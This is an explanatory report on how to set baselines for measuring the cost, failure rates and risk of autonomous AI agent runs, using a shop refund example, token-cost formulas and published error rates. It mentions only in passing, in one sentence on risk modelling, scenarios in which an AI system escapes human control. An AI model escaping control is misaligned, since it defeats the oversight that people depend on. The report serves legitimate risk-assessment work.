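# Baselines for assessing the risks of autonomous AI agent runs

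## Chat sessions, agent runs and the baselines they are judged by

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which works through a task in many steps with little or no human direction. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model, often the same one, but produces only text for a person to read. Companies now use agents to write and run code, answer customers, file expenses and move money, and anyone who wants to hand over such work has to judge how much harm the agent's mistakes will do. That judgement depends on a baseline, which is the reference with which an assessor compares an agent's costs and failures. An agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong is worse than a clerk who gets one in 1,000 wrong, but better than last year's agent if that one got one in 50 wrong.

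### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $60 back. In the first version, a clerk pastes her message, the order details and the shop's refund policy into a chatbot. The model writes a polite reply granting the refund. The clerk reads it, corrects the delivery date, sends it and enters the payment himself. This is a chat session, which is one conversation between a person and a chatbot in which the model only writes text and the person decides what to do with it. Each reply by the model is a turn, so if the clerk asks for a shorter draft, the session has two turns.

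In the second version, the customer's message goes straight to an agent, which looks up the order, checks who she is, reads the policy, pays her and emails a confirmation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a test of nearly the same task in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. Each of these steps is a tool call, a single action an agent takes through software, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. An agent run is the whole attempt, from the instruction until the agent stops.

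Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a run as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs human input. The software that keeps this loop going and carries out the tool calls is called the harness, a term listed in the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Assessing an agent therefore means assessing the model and harness together, and a change to either can change the result.

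There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one broadly, as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, also requires multi-step plans, a state that persists across interactions, and freedom to act without human approval at every step. A refund agent that waits for a clerk's approval before each action meets only the first definition. The broad definition works better for risk assessment because it includes systems with any amount of human approval, and the assessor can then find out how much each one has. It also includes borderline cases, such as a commercial chatbot that makes tool calls to open a user's files during a conversation. An assessor who wants a chat baseline without tool use has to switch those tools off.

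### What changes when the model can act

A run has more steps than a chat reply, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones. If the order lookup returns another customer's order, the payment and the email that follow will both be wrong, even if the agent carries them out flawlessly. According to Anthropic's guide, agents are harder to test partly because mistakes can spread and compound over many turns. In a chat session, the clerk sees each reply before he makes the next request, so he has a chance to catch a mistake before it does further damage.

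An agent's tools define its action space, the set of things it can do in the world (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). These actions differ greatly in what they put at stake, and Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sorts them into seven classes: reading, adding records, changing records, destroying records, small payments, large payments, and commitments to an outside party. In the kettle case, the order lookup is harmless reading and the $60 is probably a small payment. The confirmation email is a commitment to an outside party if it binds the shop to something, because the shop cannot take back a promise on its own once the customer has it.

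Acting also changes where an assessor has to look for failures. A chatbot produces only a reply, which a grader can read. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but, as Anthropic's guide points out, the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For the refund, an assessor has to check the shop's payment records as well as the agent's closing message.

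In the chat session, the clerk sees the draft before any payment is made. In the agent run, there may be no human check, depending on the setup. *How are AI agents used?* treats autonomy as a matter of how people configure the system, separate from the tools it has. The shop could require a clerk's approval for every payment, for payments above $100, or for none. Anthropic offers both approval of single actions and approval of a whole plan before work begins, partly because users who face dozens of approval requests sometimes stop paying attention to them. "A human is in the loop" can therefore describe a clerk who reads every order or one who approves dozens of requests with little attention.

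The number of steps an agent takes, its power to do damage and the checks on its actions vary independently, so an assessor should record each one. An agent that reads fifty web pages and writes a summary takes many steps but has little power to do damage, while an agent with permission to delete a customer database can do so in one call. Skill is separate from all three. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it scores on benchmarks. An agent could score highly on a benchmark of refund tasks whether or not anyone checks the payments it makes.

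### Frequency, severity and exposure

Risk combines how often something goes wrong with how bad it is when it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives the standard formulation in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework now under revision: risk is a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, turns this into an expected value over a stated period. For an agent that handles refunds, the expected loss per run is the sum

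p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one kind of failure in a run and each c is its cost. Multiplying by the number of runs gives the expected loss for a month or a year.

In an invented example, the agent wrongly pays a $60 refund in 1% of runs. In one run out of 10,000, it emails a customer's personal details to a stranger, which costs the shop $20,000 in legal fees and compensation. Over 10,000 runs, the shop should expect to lose about $6,000 on 100 wrong refunds and $20,000 on one leak. A count of failures would give almost all the weight to the refunds, even though the leak accounts for most of the expected loss.

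A bare count also omits exposure, the amount of use over which an assessor counts failures. Twelve wrong refunds are a 3% failure rate if the agent handled 400 requests and 0.03% if it handled 40,000. Older safety-critical industries build exposure into their limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. The American aviation limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear limit treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

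For chatbots and agents there are six units to choose from:

- A turn is one reply by the model, and it suits errors in the text itself, such as a false statement about the refund policy.
- A session is one whole conversation, and it suits problems that build up over several replies.
- A tool call is one action, and it suits the question of how often payments or deletions go wrong.
- A run is one attempt from instruction to stop, and it takes in a failure anywhere along the chain.
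- A task is the piece of work to be done, which may take several runs if the first attempt fails.
- An hour of operation suits agents that work continuously, such as one that watches a mailbox.

The available data often determines which unit a study uses. For its study of agent use, Anthropic analyzed single tool calls from customers' systems because it had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. As a result, long workflows with many calls count for more in the sample than short ones. The unit also affects the measured rate. If the kettle run consists of five tool calls and one of them is wrong, the failure rate is 20% per call and 100% per run, so a rate per call and a rate per session are comparable only after one of them is converted.

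Exposure also grows as more people use an agent. If its error rate stays the same, an agent makes a hundred times as many mistakes for 5,000 customers as for 50. Similarly, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says that accidental harms from chatbots, such as bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users. A model therefore has no single risk figure, because its risk depends on the deployment.

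### The five baselines

An assessor can compare a rate or an expected loss with any of five references.

- Single-session chat: the same model gets the same request without tools, and a person acts on the reply. This answers how much risk the tools, the extra steps and the looser checking add.
- A person doing the task: the clerk handles the refund with no help from a model. This answers whether customers and the shop are worse off when the agent takes over his work.
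- The previous model or agent version: the agent already in service handles the same requests as its proposed replacement. This answers whether the upgrade makes matters worse.
- No AI: the assessor estimates what would happen if nobody used AI for this purpose, in which case the work might fall to a person, wait, or never get done. This answers how much harm the use of AI adds in total.
- A fixed limit: the shop decides beforehand on a number, such as one wrong payment per 10,000 refunds. This answers whether the risk is tolerable at all, however the alternatives perform.

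The first four give marginal risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a method for comparing a new system with the one it replaces, defines this as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline. The fixed limit applies to absolute risk, which is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, and Williams and colleagues consider it a sensible approach in general. They also list a competitor's model as a possible baseline, but that comparison is mostly relevant to how tightly a developer guards its own models, and much less to whether a shop should let an agent pay refunds.

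A difference in risk has to be stated in absolute terms to be useful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, an agent with "twice the error rate of chat" may make two wrong payments in a million or two in ten.

A familiar baseline is not necessarily a safe one. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations tend to accept an existing process because it has not yet failed badly or because nothing better is available, and rarely measure its risk. The shop may not know how many refunds its clerks get wrong. NIST adds that a human baseline is hard to systematise, since AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. Sometimes, as in the scoring of tenders, nobody can say which decisions were right. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction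 for AI Systems* (2026) handles that case by checking whether a person and an AI system agree as consistently as two people do. This is a workable substitute for knowing the right scores, though two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

The no-AI baseline is necessarily an estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds it from base rates, the historical frequency of an event, and uses case studies and expert review to fill the gaps. In scenarios where an AI system escapes human control, there is no baseline risk to subtract, because such an event cannot happen without AI. A no-AI baseline also needs a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world with, say, only the technology of 2023 from one that already contains today's riskiest models, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which of the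 two they use.

### Why chat comes first

Chat is the natural starting point because chatbots are widely used, so their ordinary failures are familiar and there are plenty of real conversations to sample. The same model can also handle the same request in a chat session and in an agent run, which holds its knowledge and training constant. Any difference in the results then comes from the tools, the harness and the checking, whereas replacing the agent with a clerk would change nearly everything at once.

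An assessor comparing a chatbot with an agent must also decide whether to count the model's mistakes or only those that take effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot drafts 1,000 refund replies and 30 of them grant money that the policy does not allow. The clerk catches 25, so five wrong payments go out. An agent handles the same 1,000 requests, makes only 20 such mistakes and pays all 20. The agent has made fewer mistakes than the chatbot but caused four times as many wrong payments. The number of mistakes is useful for judging the model and the number of wrong payments for judging the deployment, but comparing the chatbot's 30 wrong drafts with the agent's 20 wrong payments confuses the two measures.

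The main weakness of the chat baseline is that many agent tasks have no chat equivalent. The uses Anthropic found in its data include agents that check the health of computer systems at regular intervals, trade cryptocurrency and watch an inbox for urgent messages. In these cases nobody asks a question, and there is no single reply to grade. An assessor could paste a system log into a chatbot and ask what to do about it, but that tests the model's advice on a problem somebody has already noticed, and monitoring agents fail mostly by missing problems. Better baselines for such work are a night-shift technician, the previous version of the agent or a fixed limit.

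This suggests that the assessor should first measure what chat sessions cost and how often they fail, then measure agent runs in comparable units, and then weight the failures by the damage they do. The result compares agents only with chat. The assessor should also compare them with the other four baselines before anyone acts on the result, since an agent that looks risky beside a supervised chatbot may still do better than the tired clerk it would replace.

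## What a chat session costs and how much more an agent run costs

To put a cost on ordinary chat, an assessor needs records of real sessions from the same kind of work that the agent would do. For the online shop, these are the conversations in which clerks drafted replies about refunds. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters or three quarters of an English word long, by the rule of thumb in an older edition of Anthropic's *Pricing*. The procedure is as follows:

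1. Draw sessions at random from a recent month. Two hundred give a usable median, but only ten of them fall in the most expensive 5%, so a firm figure for the upper tail takes more.
2. For each session, record the input tokens (everything the software sends to the model), the output tokens (everything the model writes, including reasoning the user never sees) and the cached tokens, which are input that the provider has processed recently and reuses at a discount.
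3. Convert the counts into money at current prices.
4. Add the time the person spends reading and checking the replies, at that person's hourly wage.
5. Report the median and the upper tail, such as the cost that 95% of sessions stay under, with the date of the prices.

For the third step, OpenAI gives the formula

token charge = (input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

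with rates in dollars per million tokens. "Input" here means input from outside the cache. Some usage records include cached tokens in the input total, and the assessor then has to subtract them first to avoid charging for them twice.

The median cost describes a typical session, but the monthly bill is the mean cost times the number of sessions. A few very long conversations can push the mean well above the median, so the result should include the upper tail of session costs.

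Reference costs also go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, by roughly 80%. An assessor who has kept the token counts can recalculate costs at the new prices in minutes, but would have to start again with only dollar totals.

### The price of one session

Suppose the clerk's session about the broken kettle has three turns. His first message, with the order details and the refund policy, is 500 tokens long. Each turn adds 600 tokens to the conversation, half from the model and half from the clerk. The software resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so the input is 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,100 on the second and 1,700 on the third, or 3,300 in all. The model's output over the three turns is 900 tokens.

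These numbers are invented but realistic. The older edition of Anthropic's *Pricing* assumes about 3,700 tokens per customer support conversation. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites median prompt lengths of 750 to 1,050 tokens for use without agents.

The rates below, in dollars per million tokens, come from the November 2026 editions of Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The last column shows the cost of the clerk's session without caching.

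| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Three-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.08 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 3.1 cents |
| OpenAI's chat-latest, listed for ChatGPT | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 | 4.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 6.2 cents |

The clerk's time costs far more than any of these. If he earns $24 an hour and spends two minutes reading and correcting the drafts, that time costs 80 cents, about 25 times the token charge on Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing only token charges therefore leaves out most of the cost of a chat session. A shop with a flat subscription may pay nothing extra for one more session, but list prices still provide a common measure for chat and agents.

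Energy figures are scarcer because few developers publish them. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates and derives a reference value of 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. In 2025, Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. The same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain how it was calculated. Much of the disagreement comes from what the estimates include. Google's figure falls to 0.10 Wh if it counts only the active chips, and not the rest of the server, idle machines or cooling. Five estimates for standard chat services agree within a factor of 1.8.

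At US household electricity prices, 0.34 Wh costs less than a hundredth of a cent. The provider's token price already has to cover it, so an assessor reporting energy should list it in a separate column rather than add it to the bill. The model's settings matter more. Bahi puts an answer with extended reasoning at 4.7 Wh, about 14 times the short answer, so comparing a reasoning agent with a chatbot that has reasoning switched off would attribute to the tools an increase that comes from the reasoning.

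### Why agent runs cost more

Each pass through an agent's loop is a round, in which the harness sends the model the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then adds the model's tool call and its result to the history. Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed prompt, which holds the instructions and the descriptions of the tools, and let a be the number each round adds. The first round then sends P tokens, the second P + a, the third P + 2a, and round k sends P + (k−1)a. Added up over k rounds, the total input is

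kP + ak(k−1)/2

The clerk's chat session follows the same formula with P = 500, a = 600 and k = 3, but all three numbers are usually much larger for an agent. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, builds a demonstration agent for insurance claims whose fixed prompt is 13,027 tokens long, most of it an underwriting manual. Anthropic says its standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent opens a page, and that an average web page adds 2,500 more.

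A hypothetical run with a fixed prompt of P = 10,000 tokens, a = 2,000 tokens added per round and k = 40 rounds would use 1.96 million input tokens, 400,000 for the fixed prompt and 1.56 million for the growing history. That is about 590 times the 3,300 of the three-turn chat. The total grows quadratically with the number of rounds, so a run of 80 rounds would take 7.12 million tokens, 3.6 times as many. A harness that shortens or summarises the history during the run would use fewer.

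Only 88,000 of the 1.96 million tokens are new to the model. The rest are repeats, which caching makes cheaper. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, the agent's input costs as much as 275,200 full-price tokens, and the ratio to the chat falls to about 83. This assumes that the chat gets no discount, which is plausible if the clerk spends more than five minutes on a draft, because Anthropic's cheapest cache expires after that time. If the chat gets the same discount, the ratio is about 148.

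Current discounts are often steeper. Cached tokens cost a twentieth of the input rate on Claude Opus 5.5 and both GPT-6.2 models, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, though Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store tokens in the five-minute cache. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each round adds, the forty-round run costs about $1.21 on Claude Opus 5.5, or $8.24 without caching. The chat session costs 3.1 cents on the same model, so with caching the run costs about 39 times as much, although it uses 590 times as many tokens.

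Tool fees are extra but small for most runs. Both developers charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour to run an agent on its servers. In Anthropic's example of this pricing, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents, or 43 cents with caching. But Anthropic assumes only 50,000 input tokens for the whole hour. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a median of 68,000 for a single request in agentic work, so a real hour of coding is likely to cost a good deal more.

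Caching cuts the energy use of an agent run by a smaller percentage than it cuts the price. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that a typical agentic request uses 13 times the energy of an ordinary one, or 4.8 times with caching. Caching removes 93% of the energy needed to process the prompt, but it doesn't reduce the energy the model uses to read the whole stored context for every token it writes. These estimates come from a formula fitted to measurements of 13 open models on one type of chip, so they are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how much energy a commercial agent uses.

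### Why published multiples range from 4 to 3,500

The largest multiples come from coding. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with tests that check each repair. Each model attempted every problem four times in OpenHands, a harness that carries the full history forward unchanged, as the formula assumes. On average, a run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one reply.

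The chat conversations in this comparison come from a dataset published in 2023. If people now hold longer conversations with chatbots, paste in more files or switch on reasoning, an agent run costs a smaller multiple of a current chat session. Bai and colleagues also attribute the gap to "exponential growth of input tokens", but resending the history each round makes input tokens grow quadratically. Cost forecasts based on exponential growth would be far too high for runs of several hundred rounds, because each extra round would multiply the total by a fixed factor.

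Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives far smaller figures. In Anthropic's own data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chat interactions, and multi-agent systems, in which a lead agent divides the work among several others, use about 15 times as many. Anthropic does not describe its method, define a chat interaction, list the tasks or explain whether tokens sent more than once are counted each time.

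These gaps in the description are large enough to account for the whole difference. The formula gives very different multiples for the same agent, depending on the task, the chat session used for comparison and the counting method. The table below represents the kettle refund as a six-round run, with five tool calls and a closing message. All runs and chats have the same P and a as before.

| Agent run | Chat session | Tokens counted | Multiple |
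|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds | 3 turns | all input | 590 |
| 40 rounds | 3 turns | each input token once | 52 |
| 40 rounds | 30 turns | all input | 7 |
| 6 rounds | 3 turns | all input | 27 |
| 6 rounds | 3 turns | each input token once | 12 |
| 6 rounds | 30 turns | all input | 0.3 |

The task determines the number of rounds. Bai's agents had to explore a code repository, edit files and run tests, whereas Anthropic's rules for its research agents allow only 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. The ratio depends just as much on which chat session is used for comparison. A long conversation also resends its history, so a thirty-turn chat takes more input than the whole refund run. Anthropic's average user may well have longer conversations than those in the 2023 dataset. A shop can't use either published multiple to predict what its own agent will cost, and should work out the ratio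 from chat sessions and agent runs that handle the same requests.

By that calculation, the agent is cheaper for the kettle refund. The six-round run costs about 17 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, between five and six times the token charge for the chat session, but the chat session also takes 80 cents of the clerk's time. If the clerk spends half a minute approving the agent's payment, the run costs 37 cents in total, compared with 83 cents for the chat. The agent loses this advantage if somebody has to check its work as closely as a chatbot's drafts.

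Energy estimates for whole runs are the least reliable. Bahi gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent, 440 times the energy of the short chat answer, and calls the figures for agents the least certain in the database. The estimate comes from one analyst's own usage records, multiplied by assumed energy per token. Its range of 60 to 290 Wh depends mostly on the energy used to read cached tokens, which no provider discloses and which the analyst varied between 1% and 25% of the energy of fresh input. The estimate is at least plausible, since forty requests at 4.8 times the energy of an ordinary one, as in the model by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, would use about 190 times the energy of a single ordinary request.

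### Spread between runs

An agent's cost varies even between runs of the same task. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the most expensive of four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many tokens. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured this variation more closely by running one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Identical runs typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.34. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost roughly 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is consistent with Bai's result. Thirtyfold differences are rare, but they determine the size of the upper tail of the cost distribution.

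Higher spending did not reliably improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. These results don't rule out a benefit from larger budgets, since runs are often long because they went wrong early. In web research, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Extra searches may find a missing fact, while reopening the same file adds little. A high cost is therefore not evidence of thorough work, and assessors have to measure success separately.

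The assessor also can't rely on a task's apparent difficulty to predict its cost. Of the problems that experts expected a developer to solve in under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to inspect each problem and estimate their token use in advance. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all the models guessed too low.

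A trial run is more useful. In Smékal's study, predicting a new task's cost under different instructions and reasoning settings from a single 11-cent run gave a median error of 36%, compared with 161% without the run. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user wanted raised the cost by 30%. The average cost per run rose from 12 cents at the lowest reasoning setting to 56 cents at the highest.

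The two studies found different main expenses. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work. In Smékal's runs, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because 96% of the input came from the cache at a low price. The split depends on the provider's prices and on how much the harness caches, so a team that wants to save money should check its own token counts before shortening prompts.

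### Cost per successful task

The average cost of a run is misleading if many runs fail. A shop that pays for ten attempts and gets six usable results has paid for all ten, so the full cost belongs to the six:

cost per successful task = total spending on all runs ÷ number of tasks completed correctly

An agent that costs more per run can cost less per completed task. Suppose one agent costs $1.20 per run and completes 60% of its tasks, while another costs $1.60 and completes 95%. The first costs $2.00 per success and the second $1.68. If a person also spends $2 worth of time checking each run, the costs per success rise to $5.33 and $3.79. The gap widens because the first agent produces more failed runs to check.

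Lehrburger recommends measuring pass rate and cost per task together, because a model with a higher price per token can still cost less per task if it finishes in fewer turns. His insurance agent, running on Claude Opus 5 without caching, decided all ten test claims correctly at an average of 29 cents each (range 24 to 42 cents). Ten claims are enough to catch a broken agent but not to establish an agent's failure rate, because an agent that gets one claim in ten wrong would still pass all ten about a third of the time.

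Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones, so an assessor cannot divide the average cost of successful runs by the success rate. Bai and colleagues' eight models all solved the same 230 problems and all failed the same 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per problem on the unsolved group than on the solved group, but Kimi-K2 used about two million more. The agents seemed unable to reliably recognise a hopeless task. Retrying does not help with such problems either, so the formula should cover all tasks, including those the agent never completes.

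When success rates are low, failed runs add substantially to the energy used per solved task. In *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents that run on consumer devices, an open model solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Failed coding tasks wasted about 3 Wh each, nearly nine times as much as failed web questions. With more than four failures for every success, that adds about 13 Wh to each solved problem. More than half of a run's energy went into its first ten steps, so a rule for abandoning runs that are likely to fail saves much energy only if it acts early.

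Cost per successful task includes the money spent on failed attempts but not the damage they cause, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

Excessive spending is also a failure, even when the agent finishes the job. Some early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for a simple query or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. A few such runs can make up most of a bill. If 995 of 1,000 refund runs cost 17 cents each and the other five get stuck in a loop and cost $40 each, the total is $369 instead of $170. The median is still 17 cents, so an assessor who looked only at the median would miss the problem.

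The shop should therefore set a spending limit per run before the test begins and report the share of runs that exceed it. It can use trial runs to estimate the limit. In Smékal's study, a forecast from one trial had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the settings tested. The limit should be somewhat higher still, because the cost of single runs varies around that average. The harness can enforce the limit by stopping the run, but it should not do so between the payment and the confirmation email.

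## Measuring how often ordinary chat goes wrong

A provider's usage records show what a chat session cost, but not whether the replies were any good. To find that out, somebody has to judge a sample of them. In the online shop, the assessor would go through five steps:

1. Define the error: what counts as one, how serious it has to be, and whether to count it per claim, per reply or per session.
2. Draw a random sample of ordinary sessions.
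3. Grade the replies, either by hand or with a second model.
4. Compare the grader's verdicts with those of careful people, and correct the rate for the grader's mistakes.
5. Report the rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

The shop should count refunds granted outside its policy separately from wrong delivery dates, because their costs differ so much. Factual errors should also be measured separately from disallowed content (text that breaks the developer's rules, such as harassment or sexual material). In published figures for ChatGPT, serious factual errors appear in 5% to 20% of replies, depending on the model, and harassment in fewer than 0.1%. A few hundred replies are therefore enough for a rough estimate of the serious error rate, while estimating the harassment rate takes a hundred thousand or more.

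The assessor needs representative prompts, which are requests sampled to resemble ordinary use. The random draw that supplied the cost figures will do. Asking the clerks for examples would skew the sample towards blunders, because people remember those. Developers also deliberately build hard sets from requests that earlier models handled badly. These sets are useful, but the failure rate on them depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

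### Factual errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has unusually complete figures for ordinary chat, although the models are now more than a year old. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had four models answer them with web browsing on. A grading model, also with web access, then picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors.

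The first three columns below are OpenAI's results. The last is a calculation of how many replies would contain at least one error, major or minor, if every claim had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per reply | Replies with any wrong claim, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |
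| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |

For gpt-5-thinking the first two figures are nearly the same, and a hasty reader could conclude that about 5% of replies contain a mistake. But a reply makes several claims. With 7.2 correct claims per reply and 4.5% of all claims wrong, the average reply makes 7.2 ÷ 0.955, or about 7.5. If errors were independent, the share of replies with at least one would be

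1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%

which is six times the 4.8% in the second column.

Part of the gap exists because the 4.8% counts only replies with a major error. Part of it may come from clustering, since a model that has misunderstood a question tends to get several things wrong at once, but clustering is very unlikely to explain all of it. A hundred replies contain about 34 wrong claims. If these all fell in 4.8 replies, each of those replies would have about seven, which is nearly every claim in an average reply. Most of the wrong claims are therefore almost certainly minor. With no clustering at all, about one in seven would be major. OpenAI's chart doesn't show the share of replies with any error, but it lies between 4.8% and 34%, reaching 34% only if no reply has more than one wrong claim.

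Major errors should be counted per reply or per session for a later comparison with an agent, because nothing in a run that pays a refund obviously corresponds to a single claim. If 4.8% of replies contain a major error and replies fail independently, about 14% of three-turn sessions would contain at least one. The share would be lower if failures cluster in the same sessions.

These rates describe a chatbot with one tool, web search, so they are not a pure chat baseline. Without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions in SimpleQA wrongly and 55% correctly. But SimpleQA's short factual questions are far harder than most of what people ask, so comparing this result with the earlier rates doesn't isolate the effect of search. The shop's clerk, by contrast, pastes in the order and the policy, so the chatbot's typical mistake will be misreading a document rather than misremembering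 a fact.

The grading is also open to some doubt. People who checked claims the grader had extracted agreed with its verdict on 75% of them. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, disagreement on 25% of the claims is large compared with the 4.5% rate being measured. The disagreement may be high because OpenAI checked mostly doubtful claims, but it doesn't describe in the card how it chose them. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the absolute rates, since the same grader judged them all.

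OpenAI's later cards do not update these rates. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report factual accuracy only on conversations that users had flagged as containing an error. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower factual error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets: conversations heavy in facts, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

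The 60% reduction is good evidence that factual accuracy has improved, but it can't be applied to the 4.8% to get the current rate in ordinary use. It is a reduction from a different model's rate, and OpenAI measured it on prompts selected to make models fail.

Relative figures can also differ widely depending on whether the unit is a claim or a reply. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply, so it had more chances to get one wrong. Someone who has to fix every reply that contains an error would see little improvement.

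Independent measurements are rarer and use different definitions. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem, often with the sources, in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% is close to the 20.6% for GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model of the same period, which suggests that OpenAI's grader wasn't far too lenient. This is only weak evidence, because news questions are not average questions, the 20% covers four products, and the broadcasters compete with those products for an audience.

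### Forecasting disallowed content by replaying conversations

Disallowed content is so rare in ordinary chat that measuring its rate takes a huge random sample, and a new model has no conversations to sample before its release. OpenAI's solution is deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model. OpenAI announced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

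The developer picks recent conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The developer then finalizes the grading instructions for each kind and uses the share of replies that contain it as the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model to show how accurate the forecast was.

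Suppose a user asked GPT-5.5 to polish an angry message to a colleague, and then asked for something nastier. The simulation keeps the conversation through the second request and replaces only the answer to it, so it cannot show what the user would have done after the new answer. In preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

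For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and forecast 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns. At that rate, between 8.6 and about 26 of every 100,000 three-turn sessions would contain at least one violation, depending on how much violations cluster within sessions. On average, OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Two changes were statistically significant: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

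A 40% rise from 0.05% to 0.07% amounts to two more violations in 10,000 turns, and it may be due to chance. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% significance level and did not adjust for the number of tests. Williams and colleagues track eleven kinds of disallowed content, so chance alone would produce about one significant change. A developer needs roughly 185,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise this small with such a test.

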